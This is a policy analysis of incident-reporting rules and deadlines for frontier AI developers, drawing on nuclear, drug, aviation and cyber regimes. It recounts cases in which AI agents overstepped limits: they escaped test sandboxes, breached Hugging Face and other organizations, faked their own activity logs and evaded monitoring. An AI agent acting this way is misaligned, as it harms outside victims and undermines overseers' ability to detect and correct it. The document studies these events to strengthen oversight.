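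Members of Congress have drafted bills that would override state AI laws. A House draft would do so for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. A Senate draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Neither had become law by early December 2026, so SB 53 remained in force and the RAISE Act was still due to take effect in January.

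### When the agents got out, and who knew

OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents are the first serious test of these deadlines. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

| | OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Anthropic's models and three organizations |
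|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Began July 8, 2026; Hugging Face compromised July 11–13 | April 2026 at the earliest |
| Discovery by the developer | July 19 | First signs July 23; all three identified July 24 |
| Notice to the victims | July 20 | July 27, with one not yet reached by July 30 |
| Notice to authorities | Date not public | None mentioned in its announcement |
| Public disclosure | July 21 | July 30 |

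Both developers went public within a week of the discovery dates they give, well within California's 15-day deadline. The longer delays came before discovery. Anthropic took about three months to discover its first incident, and it looked only because OpenAI had disclosed one. Neither of the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 and had already told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Law enforcement therefore heard about the attack from Hugging Face at least three days before OpenAI detected it, though nobody yet knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI later told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

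OpenAI's discovery date is also debatable. Around May 26, one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission. If a law had required OpenAI to report that within 15 days, the report would have been due about June 10, four weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined the models' behavior for an independent report, but they agreed not to investigate how well the company had acted on what it knew, according to Mission Local.

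### Did any deadline apply?

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under California's SB 53. The agents had not killed or injured anyone or caused a catastrophe, and they had escaped during an evaluation. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover Anthropic's incidents either.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The law's reporting thresholds are so high that a developer that reports nothing may be fully complying. American power companies were probably also complying with their rules when they reported no cyberattacks in 2015 and 2016.

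Later that month, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The proposal covered only conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose confidential information, so a dangerous capability that stayed inside the laboratory would still go unreported. In November, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) still urged California, in *Trust but Verify*, to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

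EU law is less clear. A hack of another company looks like the kind of cybersecurity breach that must be reported within five days under the code. But Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and that the duty to report incidents is tied to market access. The model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. If Küsters is right, the most advanced models are exempt from the reporting duty as long as their developers don't release them.

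OpenAI did report another incident to the European Commission, in which its agents took over a disused German website in May. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, and OpenAI publicly confirmed it on September 5. Two days later, the Commission said it had received an incident report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).

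The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI filed it "without undue delay". It is also unclear which duty OpenAI was fulfilling. The agents had stolen nothing and nobody had shown measurable harm, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that misbehavior without consequences has no obvious reporting deadline.

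### The European Commission's response

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. It can fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In October, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information. It had found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected any EU-based organizations.

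Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission was officially still assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A case on that basis would not depend on whether either company had missed a reporting deadline.

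## Which features of these systems would work for frontier AI, and which would not?

A list of reportable events would work well for frontier AI if it covers what AI agents do as well as the injuries they cause. A single office that takes reports at any hour would also work, though no AI authority has yet shown that it has one. Two features of drug regulation would work badly: comparing each event with a label of known effects, and finding dangers by counting thousands of reports. Protection from penalties suits employees better than companies. Above all, AI lacks an outsider who would notice if a company did not report an event.

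Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and rail. They thought these systems offered lessons for AI but doubted that aviation's voluntary system could be copied for AI. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models while they are in use, cites earlier work which found that the governance of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering offers partial lessons for AI but no complete template.

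### Events that can go on a list

A scram, or emergency reactor shutdown, is easy to report because nobody has to decide whether it happened. The control rods are in the core, and the plant's instruments have recorded the time. Some AI events are almost as definite. Copying a model's weights to an outside server happens at a particular time and place, as does an agent's login to a system its operator had put off limits.

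In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA named one such event a "control incident". Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines it as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI.) The definition excludes events in which an outsider tricks the agent into misbehaving. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that an event can count even if it affects nobody outside the company.

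In Hoefer's example, an Anthropic model was instructed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them. The episode did little harm, but it is almost as easy to identify as a reactor scram.

California's definition would not cover it. New York and Illinois will use essentially the same definition from the start of 2027. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no escape so far has clearly met that definition. The federal definition is much better suited to a reporting law, but the ten practices that accompany it are voluntary.

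The word "significant" could cause the same disputes for AI developers as it does for nuclear plants. Vague terms also help companies avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that told federal investigators that certain defects were not safety issues. One of them later recalled cars for the same defects. Exemptions can also help companies avoid reporting. Some state laws exempted thefts of encrypted data, and companies did not report these thefts even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent.

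A list of specific actions would leave less room for argument. It could include an agent using a password nobody gave it, altering its own activity log, or reaching the internet after its operator had blocked access. The list would miss some new kinds of misbehavior at first, so regulators would have to update it, as the NRC has done with its own.

Reporting rules for frontier AI would also have to define what counts as one event. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) asks whether a failure that recurs, or that spreads across many copies of a model, is one incident or many. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mission Local. One report covering all of them makes sense, as long as it states how many agents were involved.

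Dangerous capabilities are much harder to list. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model could help someone make a virus more dangerous. The model fails the standard test, passes when testers give it search tools and ten attempts, and gets a middling score from an outside laboratory. There was no single moment when the capability appeared, and honest experts could disagree about the date it was discovered.

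Ortega (2025) argues in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* for a legally required reporting system for AI threats to national security. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Ortega recommends that developers decide in advance which types of event they will have to report. For capabilities, this could mean that a developer must report when a model passes a set score on a named test. Nuclear plants already have similar rules. Their technical specifications limit how long a reactor may run with a pump out of order, so operators don't have to agree on whether it is dangerous.

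However, a developer that chooses its own test can choose an easy one, or put off running a hard one. The NRC heard in 1983 that managers might avoid evacuating a building to avoid a call, and a test is even easier to avoid than an evacuation. Someone else would therefore have to set the tests and the dates. California may move in this direction. Recommendations its governor released in November 2026, which are not yet law, would have the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

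| AI event | How the developer would know | Suitable for a list? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of a model's weights | Records of access and data transfers | Yes |
| Agent acts outside its permitted environment | Activity logs, or a complaint from outside | Yes |
| Agent alters its logs or evades monitoring | A second set of records that the agent cannot change | Yes |
| Model passes a set score on a named test | The test result | Yes, if someone else sets the test and its date |
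| Model "could" help a user cause mass harm | Expert judgment about several tests | No |

### Why AI has no drug label

A drug company can check a drug's label to see whether a side effect is unexpected. AI developers publish a roughly similar document with many of their models, a system card, which describes how the model performed in tests. According to Sidhu and colleagues, *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes including system cards in incident reports.

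A system card gives an investigator useful background, but it cannot serve the same purpose as a drug label, because no developer could list the expected results of every use. Doctors prescribe a cholesterol drug for a few known purposes, while people use the same AI model to write software, ask about their health and operate other programs.

Even a good list would create a loophole. Under the drug rules, a company can wait until its periodic report to disclose a severe side effect that the label already mentions. If a system card mentioned that a model sometimes tries to evade monitoring, a developer under the same rule could wait months to report the next attempt. Waiting may be reasonable for a drug whose dose stays the same, but an AI company may give a model more access each month, so a known fault can do far more damage than before.

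Agents do have a narrower baseline, which is what the operator allowed them to do in a particular task. In the visa case, the operator allowed the agent to fill in a form on a practice site. Aviation has a closer parallel than medicine. Boeing's engineers could see that the 737 MAX's warning message did not match the approved design, whether or not they thought the difference was dangerous.

Many of an agent's limits are unwritten, though. The federal definition covers "implicit" policies as well as explicit ones, so a company may have to decide after an event what it had implied. Developers could avoid much of this problem by recording, before each run, which networks, accounts and files an agent may use. The record would not help with a chatbot that gives someone dangerous medical advice, because nobody can write down in advance everything it may say, so a reporting rule for such cases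 has to be based on the harm.

### An office that can act within hours

A reactor operator has a dedicated telephone line to the NRC. Fischer and Presta report that when OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, it waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. Companies often argue that they need time to get the facts right. OpenAI acted on this argument, but later apologized for waiting until it had finished its own investigation and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

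Naming one office to receive reports is easy, and the office does not have to specialize in AI. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of pollution, railroad accidents and suspicious activity at sea, then forwards them to the right agencies, according to Wei and Heim. It is harder to ensure that someone who receives the report can understand it and act on it.

In Washington, several bodies share this job. In October 2026, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It then put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing the disclosure process, Hoefer reports. No federal law clearly requires these disclosures, according to Fischer and Presta.

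CISA already handles reports of cyberattacks. In 2024 it also held an exercise to rehearse responses to serious security incidents involving AI systems. SecurityWeek reported that more than 50 experts from government and industry took part, at a Microsoft office in Virginia. This experience is useful, but holding an occasional exercise is different from having staff on duty to receive reports.

NIST, which houses the federal government's AI testing center, sets standards but does not police companies. More than 400 people attended its workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). NIST still lists as future work how to divide responsibilities among developers, the businesses that deploy their models, and users.

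California has the clearest arrangement. Developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially through a web portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office handles them through its cybersecurity center but promises no response time. It has hired at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who worked on the Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53. In that report, Singer and colleagues list how to triage information about AI incidents among the choices California still faces.

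The EU AI Office has more legal power than any of these bodies, because it can demand documents and the European Commission can impose fines. OpenAI notified the office of the Hugging Face attack, according to Fischer and Presta. But the office did not send its formal requests for information until October, almost three months after the attack became public. That pace may be normal for building a legal case, but it is too slow to help anyone stop an attack.

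Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, which is different from receiving reports. In *AI incident reporting*, a 2024 paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Shaffer Shane called the lack of a reporting system a concerning gap in the UK's regulation of AI.

An AI authority could do at least one useful thing on the first day, which is to tell other developers to check their records. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) points out that companies found similar incidents at other firms only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The authority could also warn organizations whose systems an agent may have entered. These uses matter because the nuclear industry argued against its own telephone calls on the grounds that a faster office would have nothing to do, and the NRC could name few cases in which it had acted within hours.

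California's November recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. An office with that power would need engineers on call, since a mistaken order could cut off millions of users. Without that power, the office would probably need only a few trained people and a telephone, because there are few frontier developers.

### Protection for people and for companies

AI developers have good reason to worry that candid reports will be used against them. A useful report explains what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it. Hoefer notes that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. Mission Local reported that California's attorney general announced an investigation after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

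Aviation separates learning from punishment. NASA collects pilots' reports but has no power over their licenses. Wei and Heim found that systems with both aims are rare, because the two usually require opposite designs. In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the think tank GovAI calls for governments to test "safe harbor" arrangements, which reduce a company's legal risk if it reports early and candidly.

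The aviation model has already failed with railroads. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar confidential program, which NASA also runs, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim give several reasons to expect similar trouble with AI. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data. Airlines' own reporting programs depend on labor unions, which are rare in the AI industry. A regulator that works closely with a few powerful companies may also start to serve their interests.

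Anonymity would protect AI engineers much less than it protects pilots. NASA can remove a pilot's name from a report and leave thousands of pilots who might have written it. If an engineer reports that an agent escaped during a particular test, perhaps ten colleagues knew about it, and their managers can guess who reported it. Engineers would therefore need legal protection against dismissal that does not depend on staying anonymous. With that protection, reporting to an office outside the company could work well, because it would not need the employer's cooperation.

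CIRCIA, the law on cyber incident reporting, is a better model for companies than aviation's rules. Regulators can't base a case on a company's report, but they can still use evidence from other sources. This gives companies a reason to report but keeps them responsible for what they did. A broader safe harbor would risk repeating the Southwest Airlines case, in which a prompt disclosure nearly shielded the airline even though it was still flying uninspected aircraft.

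Confidentiality is easier to provide. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and requires state agencies to consider trade secrets and cybersecurity before disclosing anything, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The state may still share a report with its legislature and the federal government, and each extra copy makes a leak more likely. A leaked description of how an agent escaped could help someone else's agent do the same. That is a good reason to leave the technical method out of the first report and send it once the developer has fixed the weakness, but not to delay reporting the escape itself.

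### Who would notice a missing report?

A resident inspector at a nuclear plant may notice a problem the operator hasn't reported. A doctor can write to the FDA about a patient even if the drug company stays silent, and an airline cannot easily hide a crash. Outsiders have no similar way to learn about much of what happens inside an AI company. If a model deceives its monitors during an internal test, the only evidence may be in the company's own files.

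Public knowledge of the 2026 incidents depended heavily on chance and goodwill. According to GovAI, the public learned of them from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies their agents had breached. Google waited almost two months to announce that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Fischer and Presta write that it did so only after The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

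Regulators cannot rely on victims to notice AI incidents either. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October. A police department receives many tips from strangers, so it has little reason to suspect that one came from an AI test.

Companies' automated monitors also miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in cloud services for generative AI, in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. The study was not about escaped agents, but it suggests that a company that relies only on automated monitors will overlook many problems.

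Taking reports from more sources would help with harm that reaches the public. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, which estimated that 91 percent of collisions reached the FAA's database. Most reports came through one main system, but at least ten others contributed. Employees of the air traffic organization supplied 7 percent of the reports and added details to another 7 percent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the companies that deploy AI agents, and those that supply the computing power, may be unable to see the agents' downstream effects. Reports about agents would therefore also have to come from several kinds of source.

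Ordinary users are unlikely to report problems to a government office. In a European poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81 percent of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26 percent told the manufacturer and 10 percent told a public authority. Requiring AI companies to collect users' complaints and pass the serious ones to the government would probably produce more reports than a public hotline.

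None of this would reveal an event that stays inside the laboratory. Detecting one would require something like a resident inspector, which the AI industry is far from having. The nearest example so far is METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mission Local reports that OpenAI chose to admit the investigators and limited them to an 18-day period that began on June 26, although it had detected irregular activity in May. An NRC inspector can ask about earlier events without the plant's permission.

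Investigators also need records they can trust. Some of OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, so a company could search its files honestly and still miss an incident. The federal practices call for logs that are hard to tamper with. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that companies keep activity logs, documents about the system and information about the tools an agent used, and make them available to investigators.

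Developers can reasonably object that each outsider with access to their most advanced models is a security risk. But an inspector looking for unreported incidents mainly needs logs and internal incident records, and rarely needs the model weights. The NRC stations inspectors at nuclear plants even though the plants also hold secrets that could help an attacker.

Finding independent inspectors may be harder than keeping the models secure. One person who worked on or advised Singer and colleagues' report has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined OpenAI. California has begun to build a supply of outside assessors through two recent laws, one setting up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems and the other creating a registry of AI auditors. The November recommendations would make continuing outside oversight compulsory.

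*Beyond Training* argues that aviation works partly because it separates the airlines, the regulator and the accident investigator. Without this separation, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicize them. GovAI likewise wants independent investigations of incidents and near misses that are serious enough. But an investigator can start only after someone has noticed an event, so a permanent inspector should come first.

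### Learning from a handful of reports

The FDA has enough reports to search for patterns that no single doctor could see. California's governor's office, by contrast, counts "dozens" of recent incidents in which AI models escaped from test environments, too few for statistics to reveal much. The state's emergency office must write an annual anonymized report on critical safety incidents, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, an online summary, but if only one or two companies report in a year, readers will easily guess which ones.

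Including near misses in reporting would help, since they are much more common than accidents. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. Another estimate is that up to 300 near misses occur for every harmful event. Mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so, according to Sidhu and colleagues. GovAI wants to make these reports mandatory, and Dixon and Frase would also include near misses.

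A wider reporting duty could flood regulators with useless reports, as happened at the FDA's cancer office. Sidhu and colleagues accept that it would burden both companies and authorities, particularly if people have to read each report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that a company incurs costs only when an adverse event occurs, but companies also have to study the rule and, as nuclear operators do, examine many events that turn out not to need a report. Cal OES has defended a narrow duty, telling Mission Local that SB 53 should not make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

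Still, the burden would fall on a few very large companies that already monitor their agents. A periodic summary of near misses, separate from urgent reports, would provide most of the information with far less work. The summary should also show how much the company used its agents, because *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that raw counts cannot distinguish a more harmful system from a more widely used one. Ten escapes would be alarming in a thousand runs but might be a good result in a billion. An AI developer can count its agents' runs exactly, whereas drug regulators often have to guess how many patients took a drug.

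Regulators of frontier AI also have less need for a large volume of reports, because a developer can run the same model on the same task repeatedly, whereas nobody can repeat a reactor accident to measure how often it happens. If the developer has kept the logs and can rebuild the test environment, a single report may be enough for a good estimate of how often the behavior occurs. Regulators should therefore copy the NRC, which asks for a detailed account of each event, more than the FDA, which relies on large numbers of reports.

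The FDA's approach may suit the rest of the AI industry better. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads from one device to the next. Matias and Zhang write that developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026. There could be enough incidents involving these tools for statistical analysis, but often no large company would be watching for them or have a duty to report them. Dixon and Frase propose combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from citizens. For models that anyone can download, voluntary and citizen reports may be the only sources.

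## How long should an AI developer have to report?

A developer should have a few hours to report a danger that is still spreading, about a day to report an escape it has already stopped, and up to three days to report a dangerous capability found in a test. These deadlines are partly guesses, because nobody has measured how quickly AI incidents get worse or how long an agency would need to respond. But simple arithmetic can rule out some deadlines, and it suggests that finding a problem sooner often matters more than reporting it faster.

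### A rule for the length of a deadline

Outside help is useful only for a limited time after an event begins. Call this time W. The company uses up part of W before it discovers the event (the detection lag, d) and more while it works out what happened (the assessment, a). The regulator then needs time to act on the report (m). The longest reporting deadline that still leaves the regulator enough time, r, is whatever remains:

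r ≤ W − d − a − m

This formula applies if the clock starts when the company finishes its assessment, as it will in New York. If the clock starts at discovery, the company has to assess the event before the deadline, so the maximum is W − d − m.

The deadline also has a minimum, s, the time the company needs to stabilize the situation and gather the few facts a useful report requires. The NRC's limits reflect both the minimum and the maximum, because they leave operators the first minutes for this work and match how soon the agency might have to act.

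If s is longer than the maximum, no single deadline will work. Either lawmakers split the duty into a bare initial notification and a follow-up report, or someone has to shorten one of the other times. A company can watch its agents more closely or assess alarms faster, and an agency can keep staff on duty at night.

For AI incidents, the deadline for a first report could be very short. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes spending the first six hours preserving evidence before interpreting it. At that stage, a company may have grounds to say only that something abnormal happened, but it can report that in a five-minute call, even if the explanation takes weeks.

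### An invented example: stolen model weights

As an example with invented numbers, suppose thieves copy a model's weights to a rented server, and investigators have 48 hours to remove the copy before it spreads too widely. The company notices the theft after 12 hours and takes six more to confirm it. The agency needs 12 hours to trace the copy and get the server's owner to delete it.

The longest workable deadline is 18 hours (48 − 12 − 6 − 12). Under a 24-hour limit, a company could report as late as 42 hours after the theft, and the agency would then finish at hour 54, six hours too late.

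If the 24 hours started at discovery, however, the report would arrive by hour 36 and the agency would finish at hour 48, just in time. Starting the clock at discovery has the same effect as cutting six hours from the 24-hour limit.

The answer depends heavily on W. If investigators had 96 hours, the company could take up to 66 hours to report, which is close to New York's 72-hour deadline. If they had only 24, even a report made immediately after the assessment would come six hours too late. Detection lag also varies from one theft to the next. If the company took 30 hours to notice instead of 12, it would have no time left to report, so a deadline based on the average lag would be too late for the thefts that take longest to detect.

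### A second invented example: a dangerous capability in training

Suppose a developer tests a model every 14 days during training to see whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. If the capability is equally likely to emerge on any day, and the next test always finds it, it goes unnoticed for seven days on average. The company then takes five days to assess the result and uses all of the 15 days it has to report. The regulator hears about the capability an average of 27 days after it emerges, and 34 days after in the worst case.

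| Time between tests | Reporting deadline | Average time from emergence to notice |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 15 days | 7 + 5 + 15 = 27 days |
| 14 days | 1 day | 7 + 5 + 1 = 13 days |
| 2 days | 15 days | 1 + 5 + 15 = 21 days |
| 2 days | 1 day | 1 + 5 + 1 = 7 days |

Here the shorter deadline saves 14 days and more frequent testing saves six. With both changes, the assessment takes up five of the remaining seven days. If the one-day deadline started with the test result instead, notice would come after two days on average.

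It is unclear how realistic these numbers are. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that companies' safety policies commonly specify when and how often to test, including during training. But the number of days that usually pass between tests in a training run is unknown.

The case for testing early is growing. After the Hugging Face attack, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, argued that a capable misaligned model will already do harm during training or internal tests (Axios, *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). *We need 3rd party training run assessments* argues that testing the finished model will not be enough to show whether it is scheming, and that outsiders should also examine earlier versions.

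Frequent full assessments would be expensive. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, suggests that better automated tests and measurements taken during training could identify worrying models. A developer could then run a cheap test every two days and a full assessment only when the results raised concern.

Better evidence exists on how long assessments take, though it mostly concerns outside testers just before a model's release. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen compiled the published figures with the help of an AI model and checked some of them by hand. Britain's AI Security Institute had three working days to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, while METR spent three weeks on OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate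 for most serious risks.

The shorter periods show how long testers were given, which may be less than they needed. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because developing the experiments would have taken significant time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that too little time and access can make results less reliable.

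Five days may therefore be optimistic for a thorough assessment. Twenty business days is about 28 calendar days. A developer that tested every two days, assessed the result for 28 days and reported within one day would notify the regulator after 30 days on average, without missing its deadline.

A narrower check can be much faster. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of its Mythos Preview model's behavior before letting agents use it more widely inside the company, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. For a first report, a quick check for obvious errors in the test should be enough.

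### When discovery comes too late

OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face attack six days after it ended, so no deadline counted from discovery could have helped anyone stop it. A report could still have helped investigators and other possible victims.

An earlier reporting trigger might have helped. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the company's network, but decided not to stop the test.

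If the law had required OpenAI to report this within 24 hours, an agency would have heard about it by June 28, almost two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. With a 15-day limit, the report would have been due on July 12, in the middle of the attack. But the agency might have made the same judgment as OpenAI's staff.

Anthropic took longer to detect its incidents. It announced three in July, then in August found a fourth that dated from January, about seven months earlier. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the models did), had missed it.

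### False alarms

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. Claude, Anthropic's own model, then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents but no others as severe.

If every flag had started a reporting clock, an agency would have received 2.3 million reports for each real incident. Anthropic deliberately made this search very broad, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary monitoring. Even so, a law can't start the clock at an automated flag that nobody has checked.

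False alarms can overload an agency even after people have checked the flags. Suppose five developers each find 40 suspicious events a month, and only two of the 200 are dangerous. If the developers report all of them and each report takes three hours to handle, the agency needs 600 hours a month. One officer on duty around the clock provides about 730 hours, so the officer would already be busy about four times out of five when a new report came in.

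Now suppose the law lists the specific events developers must report, and this excludes nine-tenths of the harmless ones. The agency would receive about 22 reports and need 66 hours to handle them. One report in 11 would concern a real danger, instead of one in 100. A longer deadline could also reduce false alarms, but it would delay the two reports of real danger.

The saving depends on the list including both dangerous events. Leaving one out would make the agency's work easier but the reports much less useful.

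Industry also wants clear criteria. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that broad definitions make serious reports harder to spot and that vague definitions lead companies to report inconsistently. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says the phrase "critical safety incident" carries the same risk, and notes that CIRCIA still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after it passed.

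### What others have proposed

Published proposals for American reporting deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days.

| Proposal | Time limit | What developers would report |
|---|---|---|
| *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) | 24 hours after discovery | Incidents, including near misses |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026 | 72 hours | Critical safety incidents, including a loss of control that harms nobody |
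| Draft bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran | 7 days | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents |
| Great American AI Act, a 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act | 15 days | Safety incidents |

The 24-hour proposal explains most clearly what would happen after a company reports. A government agency would coordinate any effort to contain the danger, and companies could call it at any hour on an emergency line. The paper notes that American biology laboratories must report within 24 hours if an organism escapes containment, which is a fairly close parallel to an escaped AI agent.

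The FRONTIER Act shortened the reporting deadline from 15 days in the earlier draft to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute. The bill would also cover more incidents than California's law, because companies would have to report unauthorized access to a model's weights even if nobody was hurt. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would not require the Secretary to act on a company's report. Without a planned response to reports, it is hard to judge whether 72 hours is short enough.

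Moran's draft is unusual because it covers dangerous capabilities. The Commerce Department would tell Congress about the most serious cases within 48 hours, according to Collab365's *US lawmaker proposes mandatory reporting for serious AI safety failures*. This notice would help Congress oversee the companies, but it wouldn't contain an urgent danger.

Many countries have not set a deadline. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which excludes the United States and China, found that most of the reporting provisions it examined name a recipient but lack a defined trigger, a defined time limit or both.

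The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, doesn't propose a specific deadline either. It wants deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis, and warns that reports will be unreliable if companies have to give root causes too soon. This is a good argument against asking for causes within 24 hours, but not against asking for a bare notification in that time.

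Anthropic's experience supports splitting the duty in this way. On July 30, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment. After a fuller analysis, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and said its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis. The early announcement was still useful because it told people that the attacks had happened and how, and only its explanation needed correcting.

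The forum also prefers voluntary sharing for near misses and early warning signs. OpenAI's June 27 alert is a strong example against this approach, because it might have counted only as a warning sign at the time.

### Deadlines matched to actions

The table shows one possible set of deadlines, each tied to something an agency would do with the report. The first three deadlines would run from when the company's staff reasonably believe the event has happened, and the 30-day deadline would run from the first report.

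| Event | Time limit | Recipient | What the recipient would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent is active in another organization's systems, someone has stolen a model's weights, or lives are in danger | 4 hours | CISA | Warn those at risk and help stop the agent or trace the weights |
| An agent got past its limits, but the company has stopped it | 24 hours | CISA | Tell other developers to check for the same weakness |
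| A model reaches a set score on a test chosen by NIST | 72 hours | NIST | Decide whether to run its own tests |
| Follow-up report on any of these events | 30 days | Same agency | Compare causes and publish warnings |

The four-hour limit would leave time to spare in the invented theft. The company would report by hour 22, and the agency would finish at hour 34. The 24-hour limit is for dangers that the company has stopped but that could recur elsewhere. For instance, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its agents had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program for storing and distributing software packages. Other developers using Artifactory would have wanted to know about the flaw.

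Three hypothetical events show how the limits would work:

- At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, a monitor shows an agent logging in to an unfamiliar server during a test. By 2:40, staff have established that the server belongs to a real hospital. They must call CISA by 6:40, even if they don't know how the agent got out. CISA then calls the hospital's security team.
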